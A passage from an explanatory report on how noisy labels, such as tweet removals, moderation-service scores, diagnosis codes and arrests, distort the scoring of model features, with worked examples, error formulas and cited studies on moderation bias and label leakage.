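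Doubtful labels do not seem to explain why so many hateful tweets stayed up. Of the 103 tweets that all three annotators independently called hateful, 20.4% were gone, compared with 21.3% of those that only one annotator called hateful. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, although the 60 violent tweets were too few to detect a difference smaller than about 15 percentage points.

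The audit covers one day, about a month before Twitter changed owners. The new management reinstated some suspended accounts, but none of the hateful tweets came from an account on a list of known reinstatements. Twitter could also have removed some tweets in the ten minutes before collection, but a search of the full day's tweets for explicit calls to kill members of a group found some that had survived. Keywords identified hate poorly in this search. It returned 90 tweets containing phrases such as "death to Jews", and the researchers judged only 5 to be genuine cases.

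Other evidence suggests that the low removal rate was not specific to that date. Tonneau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 3.6% of hateful English tweets posted in 2020 were gone a month later, and leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) still describes X's enforcement of its own policies as inconsistent.

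### Scores from moderation services

Because removals are a poor guide, many researchers use a moderation service to label their data. Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is so common in research that some studies treat its scores as ground truth. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested it and four other services on four sets of posts that people had labeled, sending more than five million queries in 2024. Half the posts in each set were hateful. The table gives the error rates for two of the sets. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements, many of which express hate without slurs, while HateXplain consists of short, mostly explicit posts written by people.

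| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

Every service missed more hate in ToxiGen and flagged more harmless posts in HateXplain. The threshold is part of the problem. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 0.83, which means it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones. Its threshold was therefore too high for this material. Researchers who use the same service with different thresholds will get different labels.

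The services also relied heavily on words for groups of people. Google's flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless. To isolate the effect of such words, Hartmann and colleagues replaced a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terms for gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but terms for Latin American people often lowered it slightly.

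The training data for such classifiers is a likely cause. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the researchers' neutral terms for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data can get most of its answers right by treating the term as a sign of hate speech. It will then flag people who describe their own lives or argue against prejudice, and miss hate that names no group.

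Hate speech is even harder to detect on real platforms because it is so rare there. Tonneau and colleagues ran Perspective on their Twitter sample and measured its average precision, which summarises the share of flagged tweets that are hateful as the flagging threshold falls. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.003, the share of hateful tweets. Perspective scored 0.11 in English, 0.31 in French and 0.02 in Turkish. Much of what it ranked highest was swearing or insults that did not target a protected group.

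But the best classifier for each language placed half of the hateful tweets in roughly the top 3% of its scores. A researcher could use such scores to choose posts for people to read, but would have much less reason to treat every high-scoring post as hateful.

Language models make some of the same mistakes when they act as moderators. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o comments that people had judged harmless, and about half of the ones it flagged contained no offensive term. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." Adding a short cue about the topic changed how often models flagged harmless comments, so they were responding to subject matter as well as individual words. Tonneau and colleagues tried the newer GPT-5.1 on Twitter data without giving it any examples. It found much of the hate speech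 but also flagged a great many harmless tweets.

### Dialect and the people who rate posts

Paid annotators read whole sentences, but they can also mistake unfamiliar speech for abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace the evidence to a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. The original labels had therefore depended partly on what annotators assumed about the writer.

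Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a set of questions measuring racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. If most annotators share a bias like this, taking a majority vote of their labels will not remove it.

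A word that is an insult from a stranger can also be affectionate between friends. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of test sentences that includes pairs using the same slur or swear word in different ways. One harmless example is "We fought hard for queer rights." The four classifiers they tested correctly labeled only about 18 to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. The classifiers' training data probably contained plenty of friendly swearing and very few friendly slurs.

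More recent systems have not solved this. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current models built for moderation, on hateful sentences and harmless lookalikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished the two less well than individual native speakers did. The more capable systems were close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but did better in the other nine languages. Labels from such a system can therefore be tolerable for the English posts in a dataset but nearly worthless for posts in some other languages.

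### When people disagree about the concept

Care can reduce annotation mistakes such as skipping a line. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known cases of hate, scams or adult content in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent back any batch in which the annotator missed one.

Other disagreements come from missing information. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which might come from an adult stranger or from an older brother planning a surprise. Careful readers can disagree about it because the message doesn't show who sent it. A model given only the message lacks the same information, so none of its features could reliably distinguish the two cases.

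Even careful readers who knew the whole story would still disagree about some posts. Hartmann and colleagues describe hate speech as a contested concept whose meaning varies with the community, the speaker and the political setting. Two people may agree completely on what a post says and who wrote it, and still disagree about whether its joke about a religion is an attack on believers.

Definitions differ for the same reason. A common definition of toxicity covers any rude comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion, so "you're all idiots" would qualify. It would not be hateful under Twitter's 2022 policy, because it attacks no protected group. A feature that responds to that sentence would therefore count as correct under the toxicity definition and as an error under Twitter's policy.

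Hartmann and colleagues reviewed samples of the services' supposed errors using their own, broader definition. Depending on the service, they coded 2 to 13% of the supposed false alarms as "hate" and 7 to 12% of the supposed misses as "no hate". They were unsure about another 9 to 18%. A service's error count therefore depends partly on whose definition the reviewer applies.

Researchers can deal with this in two ways. They can choose a written rule and have annotators apply it, as Tonneau and colleagues did. A disagreement can then be a real error, since someone may have misread the rule, but the result applies only to violations of that rule, not to hate in general. Alternatively, researchers can ask people for their own judgement, keep every rating, and report how well a feature matches the ratings of different groups, such as people who speak the dialect of the post and people who don't.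 Averaging the ratings first would hide differences between the groups, and treating the minority as mistaken would assume an answer to the question in dispute.

### Health spending as a measure of need

A record can be accurate and still be a poor measure of what a researcher cares about. A well-known example comes from American healthcare, where many hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's healthcare costs.

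The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against the spending records would have shown little wrong. The gap arose because an average of $1,801 less per year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and in how much those patients trust their doctors.

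The choice of label affected the result. The researchers used the same patient data to train one model to predict total costs and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group under the cost model and 26.7% under the conditions model. The count of conditions is also an imperfect label because it depends on diagnoses, and patients who rarely see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs. The true gap in need may therefore have been larger than the measured one.

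### Arrests as a measure of crime

Researchers and police departments often use arrests as a proxy for crime, partly because no complete list of crimes exists. Most offences never lead to an arrest. According to the FBI, US police cleared about 46% of the violent crimes and 17% of the property crimes they knew about in 2019, usually by arresting someone. Victims never report many other crimes to the police. An arrest can also be a false positive, because officers can arrest an innocent person if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

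Missing crimes would matter less if police were equally likely to record an offence wherever it happened. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested this for drug offences in Oakland, California, by comparing police records with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but recorded offences were concentrated in a few mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods.

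Lum and Isaac then ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on the police records. It would have sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. If the extra patrols led to extra arrests, the next data would appear to confirm the prediction. The survey has errors too, since people may lie about drugs, but its errors do not depend on where the police patrol.

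### From an event to a record

A removed post, a hospital bill and an arrest are all evidence that an institution acted. Before it could act on the condition that interests the researcher, it first had to notice it:

$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{condition}) = P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{condition}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{noticed, condition})$$

Different combinations of the two factors can produce the same removal rate. If moderators see 25% of hateful posts and remove 80% of those, they remove 20% overall. They also remove 20% if they see 80% and remove 25% of those. In the first case, nobody checked most of the hateful posts still online. In the second, moderators saw most of them and left them up, perhaps because the platform's definition is narrower than the researcher's.

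The evidence is mixed on which of these is closer to the truth. Tonneau and colleagues simulated Twitter's moderation with the staff numbers it reported and found that reviewers could have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, which suggests that too few people were looking. But if posts stayed up only because moderators hadn't noticed them, reporting them should help a great deal. According to Israel National News' *WJC study* (2026), research across the European Union for the World Jewish Congress found that 81% of antisemitic content stayed online and that reporting made almost no difference. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* gives removal rates of about 19% for content that users had flagged and 18% for content they had not. Either nobody properly reviewed the reports, or moderators reviewed them and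 decided to leave the posts up.

Institutions also act for reasons unrelated to the condition, as Twitter did when it suspended spammers. A feature that predicts removals may therefore track signs of spam, or something else that prompts moderators to act, rather than hate. Language models can also distinguish a condition from the response to it, representing whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

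If a platform or police force logs the cases it examined, that log is often more useful than a list of only the cases it acted on. A moderator's decision to keep a post is better evidence that the post is harmless than the absence of any review. But posts that moderators kept are still unusual because they were singled out for review, so a feature's false-alarm rate will probably be higher on them than on ordinary posts.

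## How label errors lower the score of a good feature

A feature that detects a disease perfectly will still disagree with a diagnosis code wherever the code is wrong. A researcher who treats the code as correct will count each of those disagreements as an error by the feature. If the code's mistakes are unrelated to the feature's, simple formulas give the amount by which they lower the feature's score.

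### A perfect feature and an imperfect code

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and its code has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. Coders then record the disease for 500 of the 1,000 patients who have it and 180 of the 9,000 who do not.

| | Code | No code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| No disease | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

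The code's PPV is 500/680, or 73.5%, and its NPV is 8,820/9,320, or 94.6%.

A feature that is on for exactly the 1,000 patients with the disease would have a precision of 0.50 against the code, because only 500 of those patients have the code. Its recall would be 0.74, because it is on for 500 of the 680 coded patients. Its F1 would be 0.60 and its AUC 0.84. All four scores would be 1 if the feature were checked against the patients' true condition.

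When a perfect feature is scored against a code, its apparent precision equals the code's sensitivity, and its apparent recall equals the code's PPV. With the error rates that Yamana and colleagues found for Japanese cancer codes, a perfect cancer feature would have an F1 of 0.89. With the error rates that Rhee and colleagues found for explicit sepsis codes in the US, a perfect sepsis feature would have an F1 of 0.45. Differences in F1 between diseases may therefore reflect the coding more than the model.

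### Apparent sensitivity and specificity

Most features make mistakes of their own. To find the apparent sensitivity of such a feature, start with the patients who have the code. A share of them equal to the code's PPV have the disease, and the feature is on for most of these if its true sensitivity is high. The others do not have the disease, and the feature is on for them only when it raises a false alarm. Adding the two groups gives

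$$\text{Se}_{\text{apparent}} = \text{PPV}\times\text{Se} + (1-\text{PPV})\times(1-\text{Sp}),$$

where Se and Sp are the feature's true sensitivity and specificity, and PPV belongs to the code. The same reasoning for patients without the code gives

$$\text{Sp}_{\text{apparent}} = \text{NPV}\times\text{Sp} + (1-\text{NPV})\times(1-\text{Se}).$$

The formulas rest on three assumptions:

1. Every patient either has the disease or does not, and the code and the feature have the same disease as their target.
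2. The errors are independent. Among patients with the disease, the feature is on equally often for those with the code and those without it. The same holds among patients who do not have the disease.
3. The PPV and NPV are those of the code in the patients being scored. Figures from another hospital may not apply, even if its coders are equally careful, because both depend on how common the disease is.

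A feature with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95% is on for 400 of the 500 coded patients who have the disease and 9 of the 180 who do not. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 409/680, or 60%, and its apparent specificity is 91%. Across all patients, it is on for 1,250, of whom 800 have the disease and 409 have the code. Scoring it against the code instead of the disease lowers its precision from 0.64 to 0.33 and its F1 from 0.71 to 0.42.

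Medical statisticians met this problem long ago, when they had to judge new tests against older, imperfect ones. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, show that under independent errors the loss of sensitivity is

$$\text{Se} - \text{Se}_{\text{apparent}} = (1-\text{PPV})\times(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1),$$

and that the loss of specificity has the same form with NPV in place of PPV. Neither loss can be negative for a feature that does better than guessing, so independent errors in the code never flatter such a feature. The better the feature, the more it loses. The perfect feature loses 26 percentage points of sensitivity and the 80% feature loses 20, which brings their scores closer together.

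### Apparent AUC

AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the code and one without it, so its formula depends on who is in each pair. Let $A$ be the feature's true AUC.

| Patient with the code | Patient without the code | Share of pairs | Chance that the coded patient has the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | Does not | PPV × NPV = 69.6% | $A$ |
| Has the disease | Has the disease | PPV × (1 − NPV) = 3.9% | 0.5 |
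| Does not | Does not | (1 − PPV) × NPV = 25.1% | 0.5 |
| Does not | Has the disease | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) = 1.4% | $1-A$ |

Multiplying each share by its chance, adding the four results and simplifying gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{apparent}} - 0.5 = (\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)\times(A-0.5).$$

For the perfect feature, this is (0.735 + 0.946 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.34, so its AUC is 0.84. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves the same relation for any two groups that contain different shares of true cases.

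The AUC formula needs a stricter version of the independence assumption. Among patients with the same true status, those with and without the code must have the same distribution of feature values, not just the same share above one threshold.

Simulations show similar losses. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, then randomly made 5% of the reference diagnoses wrong. The AUC of a good test fell from 0.977 to 0.940, and its sensitivity from 97.0% to 92.9%. The formulas predict about 0.93 for both. McHugh and colleagues warn that even a perfect test could fail a requirement of 99% sensitivity if the reference contained a few errors.

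### Why rare conditions suffer most

How common the disease is affects the code's PPV, and therefore a feature's apparent AUC, but not its true AUC. The table below gives the scores of a perfect feature, with the code's sensitivity fixed at 50% and its specificity at 98%.

| Share of patients with the disease | Code's PPV | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
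| 10% | 74% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

If one patient in a thousand has the disease, half of those patients receive the code, and 2% of healthy patients receive it by mistake, then 10,000 patients will have about 200 false codes and only 5 true ones. Nearly all the patients labeled positive do not have the disease, so even a feature that detects it perfectly scores little better than guessing.

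A researcher may know the code's sensitivity and specificity from a chart review elsewhere but not how common the disease is in the new dataset. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula that recovers the number of true cases from the number of coded ones. With 680 codes among 10,000 patients, it gives

$$\frac{680 - 10{,}000\times(1-0.98)}{0.50+0.98-1} = 1{,}000.$$

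The answer is sensitive to small mistakes in the specificity. If the code's specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the same 680 codes would imply about 809 true cases.

### A perfect hate feature scored against removals

Platform removals are an extreme case of the same problem. Of the 240,000 tweets in the random sample that Tonneau and colleagues drew, an estimated 43,000 disappeared, including 144 of the 706 hateful ones. A feature that picked out exactly the 706 hateful tweets would be on for 144 of the 43,000 missing tweets (0.33%) and 562 of the 197,000 surviving ones (0.29%). Its AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two shares:

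$$0.5 + \frac{0.0033-0.0029}{2} \approx 0.500.$$

The 43,000 total is an estimate, but the result hardly depends on it. The audit found 18,217 missing tweets among replies alone. If those were the only other tweets to disappear, the AUC would still be no higher than 0.503.

The counts for suspended users are exact and lead to the same conclusion. Of the 17,638 suspended users, 59 had a hateful tweet in the sample, as did 643 of the 197,956 who were not suspended. A feature that perfectly identified the users with a hateful tweet would have an AUC of 0.50005 when scored against suspension.

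In the Arabic sample, Twitter had suspended a smaller share of the users with a hateful tweet (12%) than of the other users (27%). PPV and NPV therefore add up to slightly less than 1, which makes the factor in the AUC formula negative, so a better hate feature would get a slightly lower AUC.

### Which comparisons between features survive

Label errors can lower every feature's score without changing which feature scores best. Independent errors multiply the distance of every feature's AUC from 0.5 by the same number, so the feature with the highest true AUC also has the highest apparent AUC as long as PPV and NPV add up to more than 1. The ranking by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, stays the same for the same reason. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) prove both relations in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* and point out that researchers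 can use them without knowing the label's error rates.

The guarantee applies to features scored on the same patients against the same code. It also doesn't account for chance, which matters more when the scores are closer together. Two features with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 would score about 0.77 and 0.74 in the running example. If only 1% of patients had the disease, the features would score 0.58 and 0.57, and they could easily rank in the wrong order in a sample with a few hundred coded patients.

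That guarantee does not hold for F1. For example, a narrow feature might be on for 600 of the 1,000 patients with the disease and nobody else, while a broad feature is on for 900 of them and 450 patients without the disease.

| | Narrow feature | Broad feature |
|---|---|---|
| True F1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Apparent F1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| True AUC | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Apparent AUC | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The broad feature is better on both true scores, but the narrow one has a higher apparent F1. The code marks only 680 patients, so a feature that is on for many more gets a lower apparent F1. AUC ranks the two correctly.

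Precision behaves better than F1 if the researcher fixes the thresholds in advance. Under independent errors, a feature's apparent precision is

$$\text{precision}\times\text{Se}_{\text{code}} + (1-\text{precision})\times(1-\text{Sp}_{\text{code}}),$$

which rises whenever true precision rises. But researchers often choose each feature's threshold by its F1 against the label, and then the order of the precisions can change too.

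The narrow and broad features could be the same feature at two thresholds. A researcher who used the code to choose between them would pick the higher threshold and miss 400 patients with the disease instead of 100. Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues (2019) had this problem in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents*, where they used keywords to assign rough labels to documents. They could learn a good ranking from the rough labels, but not the threshold that F1 and accuracy depend on, so they set it by assuming that the true share of documents in the class was known.

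### Uniform, class-dependent and case-dependent errors

Researchers who study label noise (errors in a dataset's labels) group it by what determines the chance of an error. Most of their work is about training classifiers on noisy labels, but the same distinctions apply to scoring a feature.

| Class of noise | Chance that a label is wrong | Order of features by AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same for every case | Preserved |
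| Class-dependent | One rate for true cases, another for non-cases | Preserved |
| Case-dependent | Varies between cases with the same true status | Can change |

Uniform noise is the simplest class, but it still lowers a good feature's score. If 5% of all labels in the running example were wrong at random, there would be 950 true codes and 450 false ones, and a perfect feature would have an AUC of 0.84, the same as with the original code, which misses half the patients with the disease. Most of the drop comes from the false codes, which are numerous because most patients don't have the disease.

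The code in the running example has class-dependent noise, with an error rate of 50% for patients with the disease and 2% for the rest. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) describes this as noise where the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Other researchers describe the same errors by the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that are wrong. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) calls this a mutual contamination model. Its two rates are 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV, so the formulas above are already written in its terms.

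Real codes and removals mostly have case-dependent noise. For example, coders are more likely to record severe disease than mild disease. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients are severely ill, and coders record the disease for 90% of them but for 10% of the mildly ill. The code still has a sensitivity of 50%, and its PPV and NPV do not change. One feature is on only for the 500 severe cases, and another is on for all 500 mild cases and 100 severe ones. Neither is on for anyone without the disease. The second feature has the higher true AUC, 0.80 compared with 0.75, because it finds more patients. Measured against the code, however, the first scores 0.83 and the second 0.58.

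The formula fails here because the label errors now depend on the features. Both the code and the severe-case feature tend to miss mild cases, so the feature's apparent AUC is higher than its true AUC.

In the Twitter counts, for example, the share of users suspended varied from about 2% in the Spanish sample to 27% in the Arabic one. A feature that only recognised Arabic would be on for 40% of the suspended users and 10% of the others, giving it an AUC of 0.65 against suspension, compared with 0.50 for the perfect hate feature. Scoring each language separately would remove this advantage, but not other differences between users.

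Mathematical guarantees for case-dependent noise are weaker. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the ranking with the highest possible AUC against the labels also has the highest possible AUC against the truth, provided that errors are most common in borderline cases and the two error rates meet a further condition on how they vary. This result covers only the best possible ranking, so the worse of two imperfect features can still score higher against the labels, as the severe-case example shows.

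Menon and colleagues also consider label errors whose probability varies from record to record but is always below 50% and doesn't depend on whether the true label is positive or negative. With such errors, the most accurate classifier stays the same, but the one with the best F1 can change. Diagnosis codes rarely fit even this assumption, because coders miss real conditions far more often than they record ones the patient doesn't have.

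### Labels that are reliable only when positive

Some labels are nearly always right when positive but are weak evidence when negative, like the explicit codes for severe sepsis in the charts that Iwashyna and colleagues reviewed. Fraud records can have the same pattern. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) analyses data in which every recorded fraud is real but some undetected frauds are labelled as honest transactions. Machine-learning researchers call such data "positive-unlabeled" and treat a missing label as unknown instead of negative.

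When a label's PPV is 100%, a feature's apparent recall equals its true recall. Its apparent precision equals its true precision multiplied by the label's sensitivity, so it can be very low. Without the 180 false codes in the running example, a perfect feature would have an apparent recall of 1, a precision of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.97. If the label caught only 9.3% of cases, as the explicit codes did in those charts, the feature's apparent recall would still be 1, but its precision would be 0.09.

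A researcher with such a label should therefore give recall more weight than precision. But even recall is accurate only if the labeled cases resemble the unlabeled ones. If coders record only the most obvious cases, recall against the code measures what share of the obvious cases the feature detects, and the feature may miss many of the others.

### Discarded features and false alarms that are correct

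Researchers who search thousands of features usually keep those that score above a cut-off. In the running example, an F1 cut-off of 0.7 would reject every feature that detects the disease with errors independent of the code's, including the perfect one. A researcher could then conclude that the model does not represent the disease. Calculating what a perfect feature would score, given the label's estimated error rates, helps researchers choose a cut-off.

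Label errors also make some correct detections look like false alarms. The feature with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is on for 841 patients without the code, and 400 of them, nearly half, have the disease. A researcher who relied on the code might decide that the feature responds to several unrelated things and give it a vaguer name. Checking apparent errors by hand can expose mistakes in the label, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with sentences mislabeled for grammar.

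A feature's score can also change because coding practice changes, even if the model stays the same. Between 2009 and 2014, US coders assigned explicit sepsis codes to a growing share of the patients who met Rhee and colleagues' clinical definition of sepsis. For a feature that matched this definition perfectly, precision against those codes would have risen from 0.25 to 0.31. A researcher comparing the two years could wrongly conclude that the feature had improved.

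Trying to repair the label by marking uncoded patients as positive wherever the feature is strong makes the feature's false alarms count as successes, along with its correct detections. The fraud study proves that a similar problem affects cleaning methods whose mistakes are correlated with the score of the model under test. These methods underestimate the model's false-alarm rate and overestimate its sensitivity.

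## How a feature that copies the label's errors gets a high score

Independent errors in a code lower the score of every useful feature. Errors that a feature shares with the code raise its score, because each one counts as an agreement. A feature that shares all of the code's errors can get a perfect score and still miss half the patients who have the disease.

### A perfect match with the code

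In the running example, 500 of the 1,000 patients with the disease have the code, and so do 180 of the 9,000 patients without the disease. Suppose a feature is on for exactly the 680 patients with the code. It is a paperwork feature, meaning it follows how staff documented or processed a case instead of the patient's condition.

| Feature | F1 against the code | True F1 | AUC against the code | True AUC |
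|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork feature | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Perfect disease feature | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The paperwork feature flags 680 patients, including 500 of the 1,000 who have the disease. Its true recall is therefore 0.50, its true precision 0.74 and its true F1 0.60. The perfect feature also gets an F1 of 0.60 against the code, because F1 stays the same when predictions and labels are swapped.

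Scoring against the code thus ranks the two features in the wrong order, and adding more patients would not correct it.

The same reversal can happen with moderation labels. Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's moderation service on 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 of them hateful, and found that it flagged 385. A feature that is on for every statement about Jewish people would have an F1 of 0.98 against Google's labels, although it cannot tell the hateful statements from the harmless ones. A feature that is on for all 200 hateful statements and no others would have an F1 of between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on how many of the 15 unflagged statements were hateful.

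### Features that share some of the code's errors

Most features will not copy a code exactly. The table shows two ways in which the earlier feature, with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95%, could be on for the same total of 1,250 patients.

| Patients | Number | Feature on, independent errors | Feature on, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and code | 500 | 400 | 480 |
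| Disease, no code | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| Code, no disease | 180 | 9 | 120 |
| Neither | 8,820 | 441 | 330 |

In both columns the feature finds 800 of the patients with the disease and raises 450 false alarms, so its true F1 is 0.71. The scores against the code are very different:

| Score | True | Against the code, independent errors | Against the code, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 88% |
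| Specificity | 95% | 91% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

When this mediocre feature shares some of the code's errors, it gets a higher F1 against the code than the perfect feature does. Its apparent sensitivity is also higher than its true sensitivity, which could never happen if the errors were independent.

Subtil and colleagues give exact formulas for this case. They start from the scores under independent errors and add a term for the overlap. Let $E$ be the number of patients who have the code and have the feature on, minus the number expected if the errors were independent. Here $E$ is 600 − 409 = 191. Then

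$$\text{Se}_{\text{apparent}} = \text{Se}_{\text{independent}} + \frac{E}{\text{patients with the code}}, \qquad \text{Sp}_{\text{apparent}} = \text{Sp}_{\text{independent}} + \frac{E}{\text{patients without the code}}.$$

Sensitivity rises by 28 percentage points (191 / 680 coded patients), while specificity rises by only 2 points (191 / 9,320 uncoded patients). Shared errors therefore inflate sensitivity much more than specificity when few patients have the code.

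By these formulas, apparent sensitivity exceeds true sensitivity when $E$ is greater than the number of false codes multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1), which is 180 × 0.75 = 135 patients. Apparent specificity exceeds true specificity when $E$ is greater than the number of missed cases multiplied by the same factor, which is 375 patients. This feature can't reach 375, because $E$ would be only 271 even if the feature were on for every coded patient.

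### What researchers learned from testing diagnostic tests

Doctors faced this problem when they compared rapid tests for strep throat with throat cultures. A badly taken swab can make both tests miss the infection. If a patient carries the bacteria but has a sore throat caused by a virus, both tests can be wrongly positive.

Deneef (1987), in *Evaluating Rapid Tests for Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, analysed how errors in the cultures affect a rapid test's apparent accuracy, which may exceed its true accuracy if the errors of the culture and the rapid test are positively correlated. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, concluded that highly correlated errors raise both apparent sensitivity and apparent specificity above their true values, while slightly correlated errors can raise or lower them.

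Obradović (2023) points out in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* that "highly correlated" is vague. In Valenstein's numerical example, the new test is wrong every time the reference is wrong. The conclusion must then hold, because each error in the reference makes one of the new test's mistakes look correct. Obradović defines a weaker condition, a "tendency to wrongly agree": when the reference is wrong about a patient, the new test is more likely than not to be wrong too. This can hold for healthy patients and fail for sick ones. The partly shared feature above is wrong about 120 of the 180 healthy patients with a false code, but only 180 of the 500 sick patients whom coders missed.

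Shared errors can make a test look much more accurate than it is. Obradović reanalysed a study of a rapid COVID-19 test that used PCR, a laboratory test, as its reference. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. Both tests usually use a swab from the same place, so if there is no virus there, both will probably miss the infection. Suppose PCR misses 100 of 1,000 infected people and never gives a false positive. The rapid test finds 84.6% of the other 900, or 761 people. If it also misses the 100 that PCR missed, its true miss rate is 23.9%.

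Errors can also be negatively related. Subtil and colleagues note that this may happen when two tests pick up different groups of patients with the same disease. In the running example, a feature that responded only to signs that doctors overlook might be on only for the 500 patients who have the disease but not the code. Its F1 against the code would be zero, although its true F1 would be 0.67, higher than the paperwork feature's.

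A researcher who has only the feature and the code cannot tell which of these situations applies. In the partly shared case, the counts from comparing the feature with the code would be consistent with any true sensitivity from 42% to 100%. In the running example, though, no feature with independent errors can get an F1 above 0.60 against the code, so a score of 0.80 would be strong evidence of shared errors. That limit is only as reliable as the estimated error rates used to calculate it, and a score below it does not show that the errors are independent.

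### Codes and diagnoses in the model's input

The doctor's note is often the source of both the label and the model's input. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, explain that trained staff assigned the codes in MIMIC-IV, a widely used database from a Boston hospital, after reading the signed notes. A language model that receives those notes reads what the coder read. If the doctor wrongly diagnosed sepsis, both will find the word "sepsis" in the notes, and neither will if the doctor overlooked it.

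Some models receive the codes themselves as inputs. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict something about a hospital stay, and 37 of them included diagnosis codes from the same stay. To measure how well the codes predict outcomes, the researchers trained models on the codes alone. A logistic regression predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.976. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which staff finalise only after the patient has left or died.

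One of the other models gave surprising weight to a code for a superficial injury of the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such a small problem mostly when the patient has nothing more urgent. If so, a feature for that code would reflect what staff had time to write down much more than the condition of patients' eyes.

### Models trained to predict codes

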